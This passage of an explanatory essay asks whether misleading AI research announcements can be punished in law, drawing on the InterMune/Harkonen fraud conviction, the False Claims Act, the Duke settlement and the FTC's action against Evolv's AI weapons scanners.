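The best precedent for punishing a misleading announcement of research comes from medicine. In August 2002 the American company InterMune announced that its drug Actimmune had shown a "survival benefit" in a fatal lung disease. The trial had missed its main goal. Researchers then looked at subgroups and found that, among patients with mild to moderate disease, six of 126 on the drug had died, compared with 21 of 128 on placebo. These numbers were correct, but the company didn't disclose in the press release that it had picked this group after seeing the results.

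A jury convicted the chief executive, Scott Harkonen, of wire fraud in 2009, after a larger trial had found no benefit. An appeals court upheld the verdict, and Donald Trump pardoned Harkonen in 2021.

Harkonen's omission resembles leaving out the number of attempts, since a company that searches enough groups of patients will eventually find one that did well by chance. But prosecutors had to convince the jury that he meant to defraud people, and InterMune was selling the drug. OpenAI told readers that its ten August results were a selection, and its Navier–Stokes announcement mentioned the outside force, so neither looks much like fraud.

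Kevin Weil's post about ten Erdős problems was false, which makes it a better candidate for legal punishment. But an investor who sued would have to show that the post was material, that Weil knew it was wrong or was reckless, and that it caused a loss. He deleted it so quickly that few people could have lost anything.

American courts are also reluctant to judge science. In ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics (2013), a federal appeals court refused to treat the disputed conclusions of a journal article as false advertising. The US government's rules on research misconduct count omitting results as falsification if it makes the research record inaccurate, but they apply only to research that the government funds or is asked to fund, and AI companies mostly fund their own.

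### Can a funder or a government get its money back?

A ministry that closes a mathematics doctoral programme after reading an AI company's press release has bought nothing from the company. To sue successfully, it would normally have to show that the company intended it to rely on the statement, that relying on it was reasonable, and that this cost it money. If the ministry hadn't consulted a mathematician, a judge would probably question whether its reliance was reasonable. The ministry would also struggle to put a figure on its loss, because closing the programme would save money at first.

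Under the US False Claims Act, a supplier who knowingly deceives the federal government to get paid owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim for payment. If an agency paid $2 million for a worthless AI tool whose seller knew the advertised accuracy was invented, the government could recover $6 million plus penalties. An employee who reported the fraud could receive 15% to 30% of the recovery.

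The act also covers lies in grant applications. Duke University paid $112.5 million in 2019 to settle allegations that it had used falsified research data to win and keep federal grants. The same law would apply to an AI company that won a public grant by inventing test results.

In November 2024, Evolv settled FTC allegations that it had exaggerated the abilities of its AI scanners, and had to let some schools cancel their contracts. The company had claimed that its AI could spot weapons while ignoring harmless objects. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed some knives and guns but reacted to laptops.

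Those schools had contracts they could cancel. Mathematicians who lost their jobs because a minister believed a company's press release would have almost no case against the company, since they had neither bought anything from it nor relied on its claim themselves.
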